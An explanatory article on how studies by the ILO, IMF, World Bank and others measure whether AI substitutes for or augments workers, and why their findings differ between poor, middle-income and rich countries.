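# Does AI Replace or Assist Workers? How the Answer Differs Between Poor, Middle-Income and Rich Countries

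## Tasks, exposure and the two ways technology can change work

Artificial intelligence and other workplace technologies change jobs in two main ways. They can take over work that a person used to do (substitution) or make the person more productive at it (augmentation). Most jobs will probably see some of both. The mix may differ between Mali and Poland, because people in the two countries hold different jobs, do different tasks in jobs with the same title, and have different equipment.

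Economists have recently tried to measure the mix of substitution and augmentation worldwide, and their answers differ for poor countries. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), in *Disruption without Dividend?*, a working paper of the International Labour Organization (ILO), study generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They conclude that poorer economies face less substitution than rich ones but have a similar potential for augmentation. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, study every kind of automation, from robots to payroll software. They find that the work technology could change leans more towards substitution in poor countries than in rich ones. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each team counts and the units it uses.

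### A job as a bundle of tasks

Technology rarely takes over a whole job at once, so researchers start with tasks. A task is one identifiable piece of work, such as checking a bill or taking a patient's temperature. A job is a set of tasks that an employer gives to one person, and an occupation is a group of jobs with similar tasks.

The best-known catalogue of tasks is the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It contains more than 19,000 task statements and detailed data on 923 occupations. Much of the information comes from people who do the jobs and from experts on them. O*NET is free to download, which helps explain why researchers use it to study countries far from the United States.

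O*NET's *Billing and Posting Clerks* lists 28 tasks for the people who send out a firm's invoices. The clerk prepares the invoice, checks the billing data, works out discounts and shipping charges, and contacts customers about their accounts. The clerk also clears paper jams and weighs envelopes to find the right postage. Software that drafts invoices would still leave the envelopes for the clerk to weigh. Some tasks, such as encoding and cancelling checks on bank machines, belong to a particular kind of American office, and a clerk whose customers all pay by mobile phone would never do them.

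The other catalogue is ISCO-08, the 2008 edition of the International Standard Classification of Occupations. It sorts jobs into nested groups with numerical codes, where two digits mark a broad group and four digits a fairly specific occupation. Labour-force surveys in many countries record workers under these codes, which makes ISCO-08 especially useful for counting how many clerks or nurses each country has.

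A worldwide measure therefore has to match a list of tasks to a count of workers. Garg and colleagues start from the American tasks and use an official US conversion table to place the occupations in two-digit ISCO-08 groups. Gmyrek and colleagues instead base their scores on nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's national classification, which maps directly onto ISCO-08. That is an improvement for international work, but Poland is also a high-income country, and a Polish description of a shop assistant's work may be no more accurate in Kampala than an American one.

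### Exposure is not adoption, and adoption is not job loss

Exposure is the extent to which available technology could do or reorganise a task or job, whether or not anyone has adopted it. Garg and colleagues grade it in four levels:

- Level 0: current technology offers no credible way to shift the core of the task away from labour.
- Level 1: technology may help, but it does not materially reduce the human labour that the core needs.
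- Level 2: technology could take a nontrivial part of the core, with people still central.
- Level 3: technology could take a large part of the core, or most of the task.

They count a task as exposed only at level 2 or 3. A spell-checker in the clerk's email would be at level 1, so it would not count.

Their test also includes quality, reliability and cost, so a machine that works but costs more than it saves does not make a task exposed. Gmyrek and colleagues use a looser measure, the perceived technical feasibility of doing a task with generative AI. "Exposed" therefore has two meanings, and the gap between them is likely to be widest where labour is cheap.

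Neither version shows whether anyone has bought the technology. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) finds that an internet user in a high-income country is 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country, while exposure is only three times as high. Even when a firm buys the technology, the effect on its staff can vary. A firm with new billing software might dismiss two clerks, keep them to chase late payments, or take on more customers. The World Bank also points out that exposure scores are based on today's task lists, so they leave out any new tasks the technology creates.

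### The invoice clerk and the nurse

If a wholesaler installs software that reads each sales order, works out the charges and sends the bill, its clerks spend little time preparing invoices. This is substitution, in which technology reduces the human labour needed for the core of a task. The ILO and the World Bank call it "automation", a word that other researchers use for both kinds of change.

O*NET's *Occupation keyword search* lists giving patients their medication and watching for reactions among the tasks of registered nurses. A program that tracks the ward's monitors could warn a nurse when a patient's readings drift. She still gives the drug, examines the patient and decides what to do, but she catches more reactions or can look after more patients. This is augmentation, in which technology raises a worker's productivity while the worker stays central to the task.

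Substitution and augmentation describe tasks better than they describe whole occupations. Dictation software could write much of a nurse's medical notes, which would be substitution within a job that most people would classify as augmented. The billing program would also augment the clerk's work if it flagged a likely error before she called an angry customer.

For many tasks, the same technology can either replace or assist workers. A hospital can use the monitoring program to give each nurse better information, or to run the night shift with fewer nurses. Garg and colleagues call the way exposed work would change the labour margin. They classify it as substitution, augmentation, or either one depending on workers' abilities and how managers organise the work. Roughly half of the exposed tasks in their data fall into this third category. Any statement about the balance between replacing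 and assisting workers has to account for that half, and a study that classifies every task as one or the other will look more certain than it should.

### Why augmentation need not raise employment

Augmentation often does not lead to job gains, so we need some algebra to work out its effect on employment.

Imagine a billing company whose only cost is clerks, at a fixed wage w. Each clerk produces A invoices a day, so an invoice costs w/A to make, and competition keeps the price p at that cost. Customers' demand has a constant price elasticity ε, meaning that a 1 percent fall in price raises the quantity they buy by about ε percent. In symbols, Q = k × p^(−ε), where k is the size of the market. Put the price into the demand equation and sales come to

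Q = k × (A/w)^ε.

The company needs L = Q/A clerks, which gives

L = (k/w^ε) × A^(ε − 1).

Only the last term contains A. If ε is above one, the exponent is positive and employment rises with productivity, while below one it falls. At exactly one, sales grow in proportion to output per clerk, so employment does not change.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a review in which most experiments in real workplaces found productivity gains of 15 to 30 percent, which gives a realistic size for A. In an example within that range, 100 clerks each produce 40 invoices a day, 4,000 in all, and a new tool raises that to 50 each, a gain of 25 percent. The price of an invoice falls by a fifth.

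| Price elasticity of demand | Invoices sold a day | Clerks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,472 | 89 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 6,250 | 125 |

The tool is pure augmentation in every row, and with an elasticity of 0.5 eleven clerks still lose their jobs.

The same table also applies to a mild case of substitution. If software took over a fifth of the labour in every invoice at negligible cost, a clerk would again get through 50 a day, and the company would need the same number of clerks as in the augmentation case. The effects of substitution and augmentation begin to differ as software's share of the work grows. Once software does the whole job, higher sales require more software but no clerks, however elastic demand is.

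A threshold of one is also too low when a company has costs other than wages. Say wages make up half the price of an invoice, and each invoice still needs the same paper, postage and software fees. The 25 percent gain then lowers the price by 10 percent instead of 20. With an elasticity of two, sales grow by about 23 percent and the company needs 99 clerks, not the 125 given by the simple formula. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes more generally that making workers more efficient can reduce employment when labour and capital are such strong complements that firms cannot easily expand output.

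If the technology competes with workers as well as helping them, demand has to respond even more strongly. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms can hire AI workers as well as people. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points when the elasticity of demand is 1.5 and by 0.7 points when it is 4, although AI ends up doing about a third of the work in both cases. The exact figures deserve little weight because they come from a model, but their direction is consistent with *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), in which an occupation grows if demand for its work is elastic and technology is a poor substitute for the people in it.

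Technology can also create work in ways other than lowering prices. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) summarises the framework that most of this literature borrows from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In this framework, machines displace workers from some tasks, but higher productivity increases output and new tasks arise in which people have the advantage, and both create work. Higher incomes also change what people buy. According to *AI and jobs*, households that grow richer do not necessarily want more fridges, but they do tend to want more health care and spend a rising share of their income on it, which favours nurses over clerks. Where public hospitals charge patients nothing, the health budget, rather than patients' response to prices, determines how much care is provided.

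All these elasticities describe markets, so they can differ between countries even when the software is identical. Cheaper invoicing might attract many new customers in a country where most small firms still keep handwritten books, but hardly any where every firm already has a billing system. A measure of exposure cannot show which will happen.

### The level of substitution and the substitution share

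Two measures of substitution have similar names but can rank countries in opposite orders. The level of substitution is the percentage of all work that is substitution-leaning, and the substitution share is the percentage of exposed work that is substitution-leaning. The example here uses two invented countries, poor Arden and rich Belmar, with 1,000 hours of work in each.

| | Arden | Belmar |
|---|---|---|
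| Exposed hours | 100 | 500 |
| Leaning to substitution | 50 | 175 |
| Leaning to augmentation | 5 | 100 |
| Could go either way | 45 | 225 |
| Level of substitution (of all work) | 5% | 17.5% |
| Substitution share (of exposed work) | 50% | 35% |

Arden has a low level but a high share. Half of its exposed work leans to substitution, but reading that as half of all jobs in the country overstates the number tenfold. The level is the better guide to how much disruption present technology could cause. The share describes the kind of change that does occur, and it may shift as more work becomes exposed.

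This resolves some of the conflict between the two studies. They agree on the level, since both find less substitution-leaning work in poorer countries, but they disagree on the share. Gmyrek and colleagues report that substitution exposure is lower in poorer countries while augmentation exposure is only slightly lower, which implies that substitution makes up a smaller share of the total there. Garg and colleagues report that it makes up a larger share.

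Studies also differ in what they count as "all work". Gmyrek and colleagues count employed people. For their main country percentages, Garg and colleagues count entries in the American task list, using the same 18,797 for each of 124 economies. A task that nobody in South Sudan performs therefore counts as much as one that occupies half the workforce.

### Income groups and structural transformation

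"Poor", "middle-income" and "rich" have fairly exact meanings in this field. Every July the World Bank groups economies by the previous year's gross national income per person, measured in US dollars and adjusted to smooth out short-term swings in exchange rates. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) gives the thresholds in force through June 2027, and the examples come from the World Bank's lists.

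| Income group | Income per person, 2025 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $1,175 or less | Mali, Mozambique, Uganda |
| Lower-middle | $1,176 to $4,635 | India, Kenya, Nigeria |
| Upper-middle | $4,636 to $14,375 | Brazil, China, Indonesia |
| High | more than $14,375 | Chile, Poland, United States |

The lines between income groups are somewhat arbitrary, and countries can cross them for reasons unrelated to how people work. Six countries moved up a group this year, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026). Viet Nam moved up through rapid export growth, while Togo left the low-income group mainly because a census cut its population estimate by 11.7 percent, which raised its measured income per head. Studies also keep the groups that were current when their data were assembled. Garg and colleagues, for example, use the groups for fiscal 2025, when Viet Nam and the Philippines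 still counted as lower-middle-income.

The kind of work people do usually changes as a country moves up through these groups. As an economy grows, workers and output move from agriculture to manufacturing and services, a shift called structural transformation. Some farmers' children become invoice clerks and nurses, so a country's exposure can rise even in years when the technology does not change.

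## What measures with one score per occupation show

Labour-force surveys already record how many clerks and farmers a country has, so the harder part of comparing countries is scoring the jobs. Most researchers do that once for the whole world. A fixed-score measure gives an occupation the same exposure score in every country, so countries differ only in their mix of jobs. Write e(o, c) for the share of country c's workers who are in occupation o, and let G be a group of occupations with the same label, such as "likely to be automated". The group's share of the country's jobs is

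share(G, c) = Σ e(o, c), added up over every occupation o in G.

The measure differs between countries only through e. A cashier in Bamako gets the same score as a cashier in Warsaw, although their tasks may differ. *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023) defends this assumption by pointing out that the job classification captures some of the difference. A factory worker who uses hardly any machinery is classified as a manufacturing labourer rather than a machine operator, and so gets a different score.

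Two fixed-score measures supply most of the figures for poor countries. The ILO built one with NASK, a Polish national research institute. Staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) built the other. The two measures broadly agree on which jobs are exposed. *The Privilege of Exposure* (2026) ranks 130 groups of occupations in India by the ILO–NASK index and by two indices built on American data, one of which is the starting point for the IMF's measure. The rank correlations between the ILO–NASK index and the American ones are 0.81 to 0.83, where 1 means an identical order. The ILO–NASK and IMF measures differ on what happens to exposed jobs, by enough to reverse the comparison between rich and poor countries.

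### The ILO–NASK index: mean and spread

The ILO published its current index in 2025 in *Generative AI and Jobs: A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*. According to a summary of the study, the researchers surveyed 1,640 workers in Poland's main occupational groups and collected 52,558 ratings of how far AI could automate 2,861 tasks. International experts then discussed the scores over several rounds. The team used the results to build an AI assistant that scored the tasks in the ISCO-08 documentation. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), which applies the index to national employment figures, counts 3,265 scored tasks in 427 of the 436 detailed occupations.

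Two statistics then determine an occupation's category. If its n tasks have scores x₁ to xₙ, between 0 and 1, the mean and the standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) are

μ = (1/n) Σ xᵢ and σ = √[(1/n) Σ (xᵢ − μ)²].

In an invented example, an invoice clerk has four tasks that score 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, which gives a mean of 0.65 and a spread of 0.05. AI could do a good part of every task, so little is left to rebuild the job around. A shop assistant whose tasks score 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 has a mean of 0.35 and a spread of 0.25. Software might handle the stock records and price queries, but a person would still have to fill the shelves.

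Gmyrek and colleagues describe six categories built on this idea.

| Category | Pattern of task scores | Leans towards |
|---|---|---|
| Not exposed | Low, with little variation | Neither |
| Minimal exposure | Low on average, with a few moderate tasks | Neither |
| Gradient 1 | Fairly low mean, wide spread | Augmentation |
| Gradient 2 | Moderate mean, mixed tasks | Augmentation |
| Gradient 3 | High mean | Substitution |
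| Gradient 4 | Highest mean, narrow spread | Substitution |

Gmyrek and colleagues cite American research by Hampole and others, who found that demand for labour falls as the average exposure of a job's tasks rises, but grows when exposure varies more from task to task. This is some evidence for the assumption behind the gradients, although it comes from one rich country.

The rule has two weaknesses. A simple mean counts every task equally, so weighing envelopes matters as much as preparing invoices, even if the first takes five minutes a day and the second takes six hours. The scores also measure whether AI could do a task, but not whether anyone would let it.

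### The IMF index: context and training

The IMF's measure starts from an exposure index by the researchers Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans. They list ten applications of AI, such as translation and image recognition, and 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension. For each ability j they add up its relatedness to the ten applications, which gives A_j. An occupation's exposure is then a weighted average over abilities,

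exposure = Σ A_j L_j I_j / Σ L_j I_j,

where L_j measures how common the ability is in the occupation and I_j how important it is. A high score means that AI and the worker draw on similar abilities. It does not show whether AI would help or replace the worker.

To separate those cases, Pizzinelli and colleagues add an index of complementarity, θ. It uses 11 of the 57 "work contexts" in O*NET, plus the training a job requires, sorted into six components:

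- Communication: face-to-face contact and public speaking.
- Responsibility: for outcomes and for other people's health.
- Physical conditions: outdoor work and closeness to other people.
- Criticality: the consequences of errors, and the freedom and frequency of decisions.
- Routine: how little of the job is automated already, and how unstructured it is.
- Skills: the education, training and experience needed, on a five-step scale.

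Each component is an average on a scale up to 100. θ is the average of the six, divided by 100. The lowest value is 0.31, for people who cut and trim material by hand, and the highest is 0.78, for oral and maxillofacial surgeons. The adjusted exposure is

adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (θ − 0.31)).

For the hand cutter, the bracket equals 1, so exposure stays the same. At the median θ of 0.58 it is 0.73, and for the surgeon it is 0.53, so complementarity can reduce an occupation's exposure by almost half.

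The lowest level of training counts as 20 and the highest as 100, and skills are one of six components, so training alone can move θ by 0.13. That is more than a quarter of the difference between the hand cutter's θ and the surgeon's. Pizzinelli and colleagues reason that occupations with long training can add AI to the curriculum. They acknowledge that they chose the contexts by their own judgement, but their results when they drop one component at a time suggest that none has an excessive influence.

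The name "complementarity" is slightly misleading, because θ mostly measures how well a job is shielded from AI working without supervision. A well-shielded worker may get no help from AI. Surgeons, for example, have the highest θ of any occupation but fall in the low-exposure half. In *Gen-AI*, Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024) therefore apply the distinction only to exposed jobs. They split occupations at the median of exposure and the median of complementarity, and report three groups: high exposure with low complementarity, high exposure with high complementarity, and low exposure.

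### A clerk, a shop assistant, a driver and a judge

| Job | ILO–NASK index | IMF measure |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Mostly Gradients 3 and 4: substitution | High exposure, low complementarity |
| Shop assistant | Gradient 1: augmentation | Probably high exposure, low complementarity |
| Driver | Gradient 1: augmentation | Probably low exposure |
| Judge | Probably Gradient 1 or 2: augmentation | High exposure, high complementarity |

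Clerks are the easy case. They work with text and numbers, so their task scores are high and vary little. Their work is also structured, needs only moderate training and seldom puts anyone's health at stake. Pizzinelli and colleagues find that clerical jobs have the highest exposure of any broad occupational group after the adjustment.

Both measures probably also put judges on the augmentation side, but for different reasons. Cazzaniga and colleagues use judges as their main example of shielding because AI can analyse legal text well, but society is unlikely to let it make rulings unsupervised. The ILO rule doesn't account for public acceptance. Under that rule, the classification would depend on judges' tasks having a mixture of scores, presumably high for summarising case files and low for hearing witnesses. If people came to believe that AI could do all of a judge's tasks, judges would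 move towards Gradient 4 under the ILO rule, but would stay on the augmentation side under the IMF measure for as long as the public objected to unsupervised AI rulings.

Gmyrek and colleagues place both drivers and sales workers in Gradient 1. Software can handle a taxi driver's bookings and route planning, but generative AI does not steer the car. The IMF's measure most likely leaves drivers out altogether, since it gives manual work low exposure scores.

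Shop assistants are the hardest to classify with the IMF's method. Contact with customers raises θ, while short training and mistakes that do little harm lower it. Pizzinelli and colleagues report that complementarity varies widely among service and sales jobs, and that retail jobs are more exposed than manual ones. Classifying shop assistants as "high exposure, low complementarity" is therefore an inference, although the country totals support it.

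### What the measures find by income group

The ILO's first index dates from 2023, and *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond, 2025) gives its results in a later journal version. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored the tasks of all 436 ISCO occupations. The study found that 0.4 percent of jobs in low-income countries were open to automation, compared with 5.5 percent in high-income countries. For augmentation, the figures were 10.4 and 13.4 percent.

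With the 2025 index, the ILO put total exposure at 34 percent of employment in high-income countries, 25 percent in upper-middle-income, 20 percent in lower-middle-income and 11 percent in low-income countries. The figures also depend on which surveys are used. Gmyrek and colleagues applied the same index to a different set of surveys and got about 32 percent for high-income countries and 15 percent for low-income ones. They had detailed occupational codes for 50 countries. For each of the others, they borrowed average scores from a "donor" country with a similar job mix, income, population and internet use, so differences of a few points in the poorest countries mean little.

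The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, which uses the ILO's scores, puts 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries in the automation group, against 14.2 percent in high-income countries. For augmentation, the World Bank's press release gives 16.2 and 18.7 percent, respectively. These are new calculations from the ILO's index, so they don't independently confirm it.

In Cazzaniga and colleagues' original figures for 142 countries, the low- and high-complementarity shares are 33 and 27 percent in advanced economies, 24 and 16 percent in emerging markets, and 18 and 8 percent in low-income countries. Division gives the substitution share, which for the World Bank's developing countries is 4.5 / (4.5 + 16.2), or about 22 percent.

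| Measure | Country group | Substitution-leaning (% of jobs) | Augmentation-leaning (% of jobs) | Substitution share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO, 2023 index | Low-income | 0.4 | 10.4 | 4% |
| | High-income | 5.5 | 13.4 | 29% |
| World Bank, with the 2025 index | Low- and middle-income | 4.5 | 16.2 | 22% |
| | High-income | 14.2 | 18.7 | 43% |
| IMF | Low-income | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| | Emerging | 24 | 16 | 60% |
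| | Advanced | 33 | 27 | 55% |

In all three sets of figures, the share of workers in jobs that AI could take over rises with national income. That share is three times as high in rich countries as in poor ones in the World Bank's figures, and less than twice as high in the IMF's. Among jobs exposed to AI, the share that AI could take over rather than assist is higher in rich countries with the ILO's scores, but higher in poor countries with the IMF's.

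The IMF's levels are also much higher throughout, mostly because of where the researchers draw the line for exposure. The World Bank notes that the ILO's four gradients cover about a quarter of all occupations, while a line at the median covers half by construction. Moving the ILO's line to the median gives total exposure comparable to the IMF's. But it would not reverse the order of the shares, because the added occupations would have even lower average scores and the ILO's rule would hardly place them in the substitution group.

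The country groups do not match either. *AI, Work, Macroeconomic Impacts, and Distribution*, Melina's slides on the IMF study, lists 35 advanced economies, 67 emerging markets and 40 low-income countries. The World Bank's sample has 47 high-income countries and only 17 low-income ones, so the World Bank must classify many of the IMF's low-income countries as middle-income. This makes the comparison less exact but cannot explain a reversal, since both of the IMF's poorer groups have higher shares than its advanced economies. The averages also hide wide variation. Across the IMF's low-income countries, the low-complementarity group makes up between 1.4 and 33 percent of employment.

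### Why the order reverses

The reversal comes from a few large occupations that the two rules classify differently. Suppose a poor country and a rich one each have 1,000 workers. Both have the same number of shop assistants and drivers, but the rich country has ten times as many clerks and professionals. Everyone else does unexposed work. The ILO's rule counts clerks as substitution and the other three jobs as augmentation. The IMF's rule counts clerks and shop assistants as substitution, counts professionals as augmentation and leaves drivers out.

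| | Poor country | Rich country |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 10 | 100 |
| Shop assistants | 60 | 60 |
| Drivers | 20 | 20 |
| Judges and similar professionals | 10 | 100 |
| Substitution share, ILO rule | 10% | 36% |
| Substitution share, IMF rule | 88% | 62% |

Both calculations use the same workers, and the answer in this example depends on how shop assistants are classified. If the IMF's rule put them in the high-complementarity group, the shares would be about 13 percent in the poor country and 38 percent in the rich one, the same order as the ILO's. If it left them out as unexposed, both shares would be 50 percent.

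Gmyrek and colleagues report that shop sales assistants make up 6.7 percent of employment in Poland and 5.1 percent in Guinea-Bissau, one of the world's poorest countries. Car, taxi and van drivers make up 1.6 percent in Poland and 1.4 percent in Guinea-Bissau. These Gradient 1 jobs are about as common in poor countries as in rich ones, which helps explain why the ILO finds a similar potential for augmentation everywhere. Clerical jobs are much rarer in poor countries, so the ILO's estimate of automation potential is much lower there.

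The IMF's figure for low-income countries is harder to explain without sales workers. If only about 4.5 percent of jobs in the developing world fall in the ILO's automation group, clerks and similar office workers cannot account for the IMF's 18 percent, and roughly 13 of those 18 points must come from jobs that the ILO regards as open to augmentation or barely exposed. Commerce is the most plausible source, because Gmyrek and colleagues find that it accounts for the largest share of exposed employment in low-income countries. The IMF's calculation for 142 countries also uses broad, two-digit occupational groups. The ISCO group for sales workers includes market vendors, shop assistants, cashiers and telephone sales staff, so a single label determines how a large part of a poor country's workforce is classified.

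In rich countries, the important occupations are the professions. Cazzaniga and colleagues find that professional and managerial jobs, which are common in Britain and scarce in India, are typically both exposed to AI and well shielded from substitution. This lowers the substitution share in rich countries. Professionals are less protected under the ILO's rule. Gmyrek and colleagues find many information technology and business administration professionals in Gradients 3 and 4, so the same white-collar workforce raises that share.

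Which label is more convincing depends on the job. For sales workers, the ILO's label is closer to what substitution means, because it starts from what AI could do in the job. A low θ shows only that a shop assistant needs little training and that her mistakes do little harm, and neither fact makes AI able to do physical tasks such as stacking shelves. The IMF's 69 percent is therefore a poor guide to how much exposed work in low-income countries AI would take over. But "augmentation" also overstates how much AI would help a market vendor who might, at best, use it for a few messages to suppliers. Many of these workers will probably see little change of either kind, and there are enough of them to determine the poor countries' share under both rules.

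The IMF's measure, unlike the ILO's, includes law, trust and liability, which do affect whether an employer can replace professionals such as accountants and doctors. But these conditions may differ between countries. Cazzaniga and colleagues suggest that patients in low-income countries with few doctors may welcome AI consultations that patients elsewhere would refuse. The IMF's θ has one value per occupation worldwide, so it cannot reflect such differences.

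Neither measure has a category for work that AI could either replace or assist, which made up about half of the exposed tasks in Garg and colleagues' data. The ILO's 2023 index had a residual group called the "big unknown", which the 2025 gradients replaced. The gradients are easier to read, but whether AI will replace or assist workers in those jobs is still uncertain.

### How the scores age

Sorting jobs by the spread of their task scores works only while the scores are up to date. Gmyrek and colleagues give public relations specialists as an example of an occupation in Gradients 1 and 2. Suppose that drafting tasks score 0.7 today, that planning campaigns and handling journalists score 0.3, and that AI then improves. The table compares this example with a bricklayer, using invented scores for both.

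| Job | Scores now | Mean and spread | Scores with better AI | Mean and spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public relations specialist | 0.7, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.50 and 0.20 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.75 and 0.05 |
| Bricklayer | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10 and 0 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.20 and 0.17 |

The specialist's job moves from the augmentation side towards Gradient 4, although the job itself hasn't changed. The bricklayer's job moves from the unexposed group towards Gradient 1, where it counts as augmentation. Office jobs are concentrated in rich countries and manual jobs in poor ones, so better AI would probably widen the gap in substitution shares that the ILO's scores show. In poor countries, the substitution share could even fall for a while, because newly exposed manual jobs would count as augmentation.

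The World Bank has modelled part of this process. In its moderate scenario, 2.5 percent of the occupations not yet exposed become exposed each year, which brings exposure in low- and middle-income countries to 25 percent of employment by 2035. In its advanced scenario, AI spreads to routine manual work, 10 percent become exposed each year, and exposure passes 50 percent. Both scenarios assume that today's mix of jobs stays the same. They estimate how many jobs become exposed, but not how many already exposed jobs move from augmentation to substitution.

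The ILO's two indices cannot fill that gap. The automation figure for high-income countries rose from 5.5 percent with the 2023 index to 14.2 percent with the 2025 one, but the scoring method, the categories and the employment data all changed. The two indices rank occupations similarly, with a correlation of 0.91 in the World Bank's comparison. Much of the rise may therefore come from redrawn categories, and the share due to AI progress could be small or large.

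A different problem with the IMF's measure is that it sets its cutoffs at the median, so half of all occupations would still count as "high exposure" and half as "high complementarity" if they were scored again for a far more capable AI. Yet Pizzinelli and colleagues expect complementarity to become less relevant as AI grows more accurate and people trust it more. They also say that the measure suits comparisons between occupations and cannot give a headline number of exposed workers, but the IMF's well-known estimate that almost 40 percent of jobs worldwide are exposed is such a number.

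The choice of rater also affects the scores. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) builds an exposure index for Britain nine times, using a different language model to rate the tasks each time. On average, workers in the two more skilled groups of occupations rank 37 percentile points above those in the two less skilled groups, and the gap is at least 31 points with every model. The two upper groups are only four points apart, and two of the nine models reverse their order. Broad contrasts, such as the one between clerks and farmers, are therefore reliable, but the border between Gradients 2 and 3, which determines whether a job counts as augmented or automated, depends on much finer differences.

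Newer studies of single countries try to keep scores current. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) scores American occupations at successive stages of AI capability and compares the changes with the share of workers who use generative AI. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (November 2026) offers an open index that other researchers can re-estimate. It weights tasks by the time workers spend on them, which avoids the envelope problem, and calibrates the scores against observed use of Anthropic's model Claude. It notes that low use of Claude does not mean AI cannot help with a task, because people may be using a product the data do not cover.

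The international figures have changed more slowly. *The Jagged Global Economy*, from July 2026, and the World Bank's August report both rely on the ILO's 2025 scores. *Who Counts as Exposed?* points out that AI systems can now operate browsers and software tools and carry out multi-step tasks under a person's direction, so they could do more of a clerk's or an accountant's job. The World Bank's 14.2 percent for high-income countries is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Its 4.5 percent for developing countries may be too low for the same reason, but probably by less, because fewer people there work in offices.

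## The same occupation holds different tasks in richer and poorer countries

An accountant in Singapore and an accountant in Ghana share an occupation code, so a fixed-score measure gives them the same AI exposure even though their tasks may have little in common. The Singaporean might build forecasts in a spreadsheet and email advice to clients, while the Ghanaian might copy receipts into a paper ledger and carry forms to the tax office. Generative AI could help with the forecasts and emails immediately, but it can't help with the ledger until someone photographs the pages or types them up. A task-adjusted measure corrects an occupation's score for the tasks its workers do in each country.

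### Job mix and task content

A country's average exposure depends on which jobs people hold and on how exposed each job is there. Write e(o, c) for the share of country c's workers in occupation o, as before, and x(o, c) for that occupation's exposure in that country. Average exposure is Σ e(o, c) × x(o, c), and the gap between a poor country P and a rich country R has three parts:

- Job mix: Σ [e(o, P) − e(o, R)] × x(o, R)
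- Within occupations: Σ e(o, R) × [x(o, P) − x(o, R)]
- Interaction: Σ [e(o, P) − e(o, R)] × [x(o, P) − x(o, R)]

Here is an invented example with only two occupations.

| | Rich country: share of jobs | Rich country: exposure | Poor country: share of jobs | Poor country: exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 40% | 0.8 | 20% | 0.5 |
| Manual work | 60% | 0.2 | 80% | 0.1 |

Average exposure is 0.44 in the rich country and 0.18 in the poor one, a gap of 0.26. Differences in job mix contribute 0.12 and differences in task content contribute 0.18. These add up to 0.30, but the interaction between them subtracts 0.04 because the poor country has fewer of the office jobs whose tasks differ most. A fixed-score measure that used the rich country's scores for both countries would give a gap of 0.12, less than half the actual gap.

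### Asking workers what they do

To fill in x(o, c), researchers rely mainly on two surveys of what people do at work in different countries. The Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC) is run by the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Its respondents, aged 16 to 65, take tests of skills such as literacy and report how often they do things like read manuals, calculate budgets or write computer code at work. The World Bank's STEP survey puts similar questions to people aged 15 to 64 in the cities of low- and middle-income countries. PIAAC respondents mostly answer on a scale from "never" to "every day", while most STEP questions are yes-or-no.

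Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025), in *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, use both surveys, plus one of Chinese cities, to adjust the index by Felten, Raj and Seamans that underlies the IMF's measure. O*NET records the abilities in that index only for American jobs, so the researchers estimate them from survey answers instead:

1. They keep 35 of the 52 abilities. Those they drop, such as explosive strength, have little to do with AI and are hard to infer from the survey.
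2. For each ability, they use American workers' answers to between three and eight PIAAC questions to predict how much the worker's occupation relies on it. This gives each answer a weight, β.
3. They apply these weights to workers' answers in 53 countries. Worker i's exposure is (1/Y) × Σ A_j × (Σ β_jn Q_in), where A_j is the exposure of ability j to AI, Q_in is the worker's answer to question n, and Y is the number of abilities relevant to the occupation.
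4. For another 55 countries, they predict each occupation's score from national figures such as income per person, internet use and university enrolment.

The new scores have a correlation of 0.91 with the original index across American occupations, so the survey questions are a reasonable substitute for O*NET's abilities in the United States. The models used for the predictions in the last step account for 84 percent of the variation in managers' scores but only 25 percent for elementary occupations, such as cleaners and labourers. India, Pakistan and Brazil are among the countries with predicted scores.

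With fixed scores, average exposure in the least developed countries surveyed is about 0.5 US standard deviations below the American average. With task-adjusted scores, the gap is 0.8. If American workers' scores follow a bell curve, the average worker in those countries would rank at about the 31st percentile of American workers on the first measure and the 21st on the second. *Workers' Exposure to Artificial Intelligence Across Development Stages* (Lewandowski, Madoń and Park, 2026), a later edition of the study, also reports 0.8 and describes it as the gap between low- and high-income countries.

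"Low-income" is a loose description here, because the poorest country with survey data is Kenya, which the World Bank classes as lower-middle-income. The researchers make no predictions for countries poorer than Kenya was at the time, so Mali, Mozambique and Uganda are missing. The true gap for such countries may be larger.

### Computers, education and the professions

In Lewandowski and colleagues' data, differences in tasks within occupations account for 78 percent of the variation between countries, and differences in job mix account for 31 percent. As in the example above, the interaction between the two is negative (−9 percent) because poorer countries have fewer of the jobs whose tasks differ most.

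Managers, professionals and technicians have clearly higher exposure to AI in richer countries. Clerks have the highest exposure in every income group, and it changes little with national income except in the very richest countries. Exposure among elementary workers shows no consistent relationship with income. An accountant's work therefore seems to differ between Ghana and Singapore much more than a cleaner's does.

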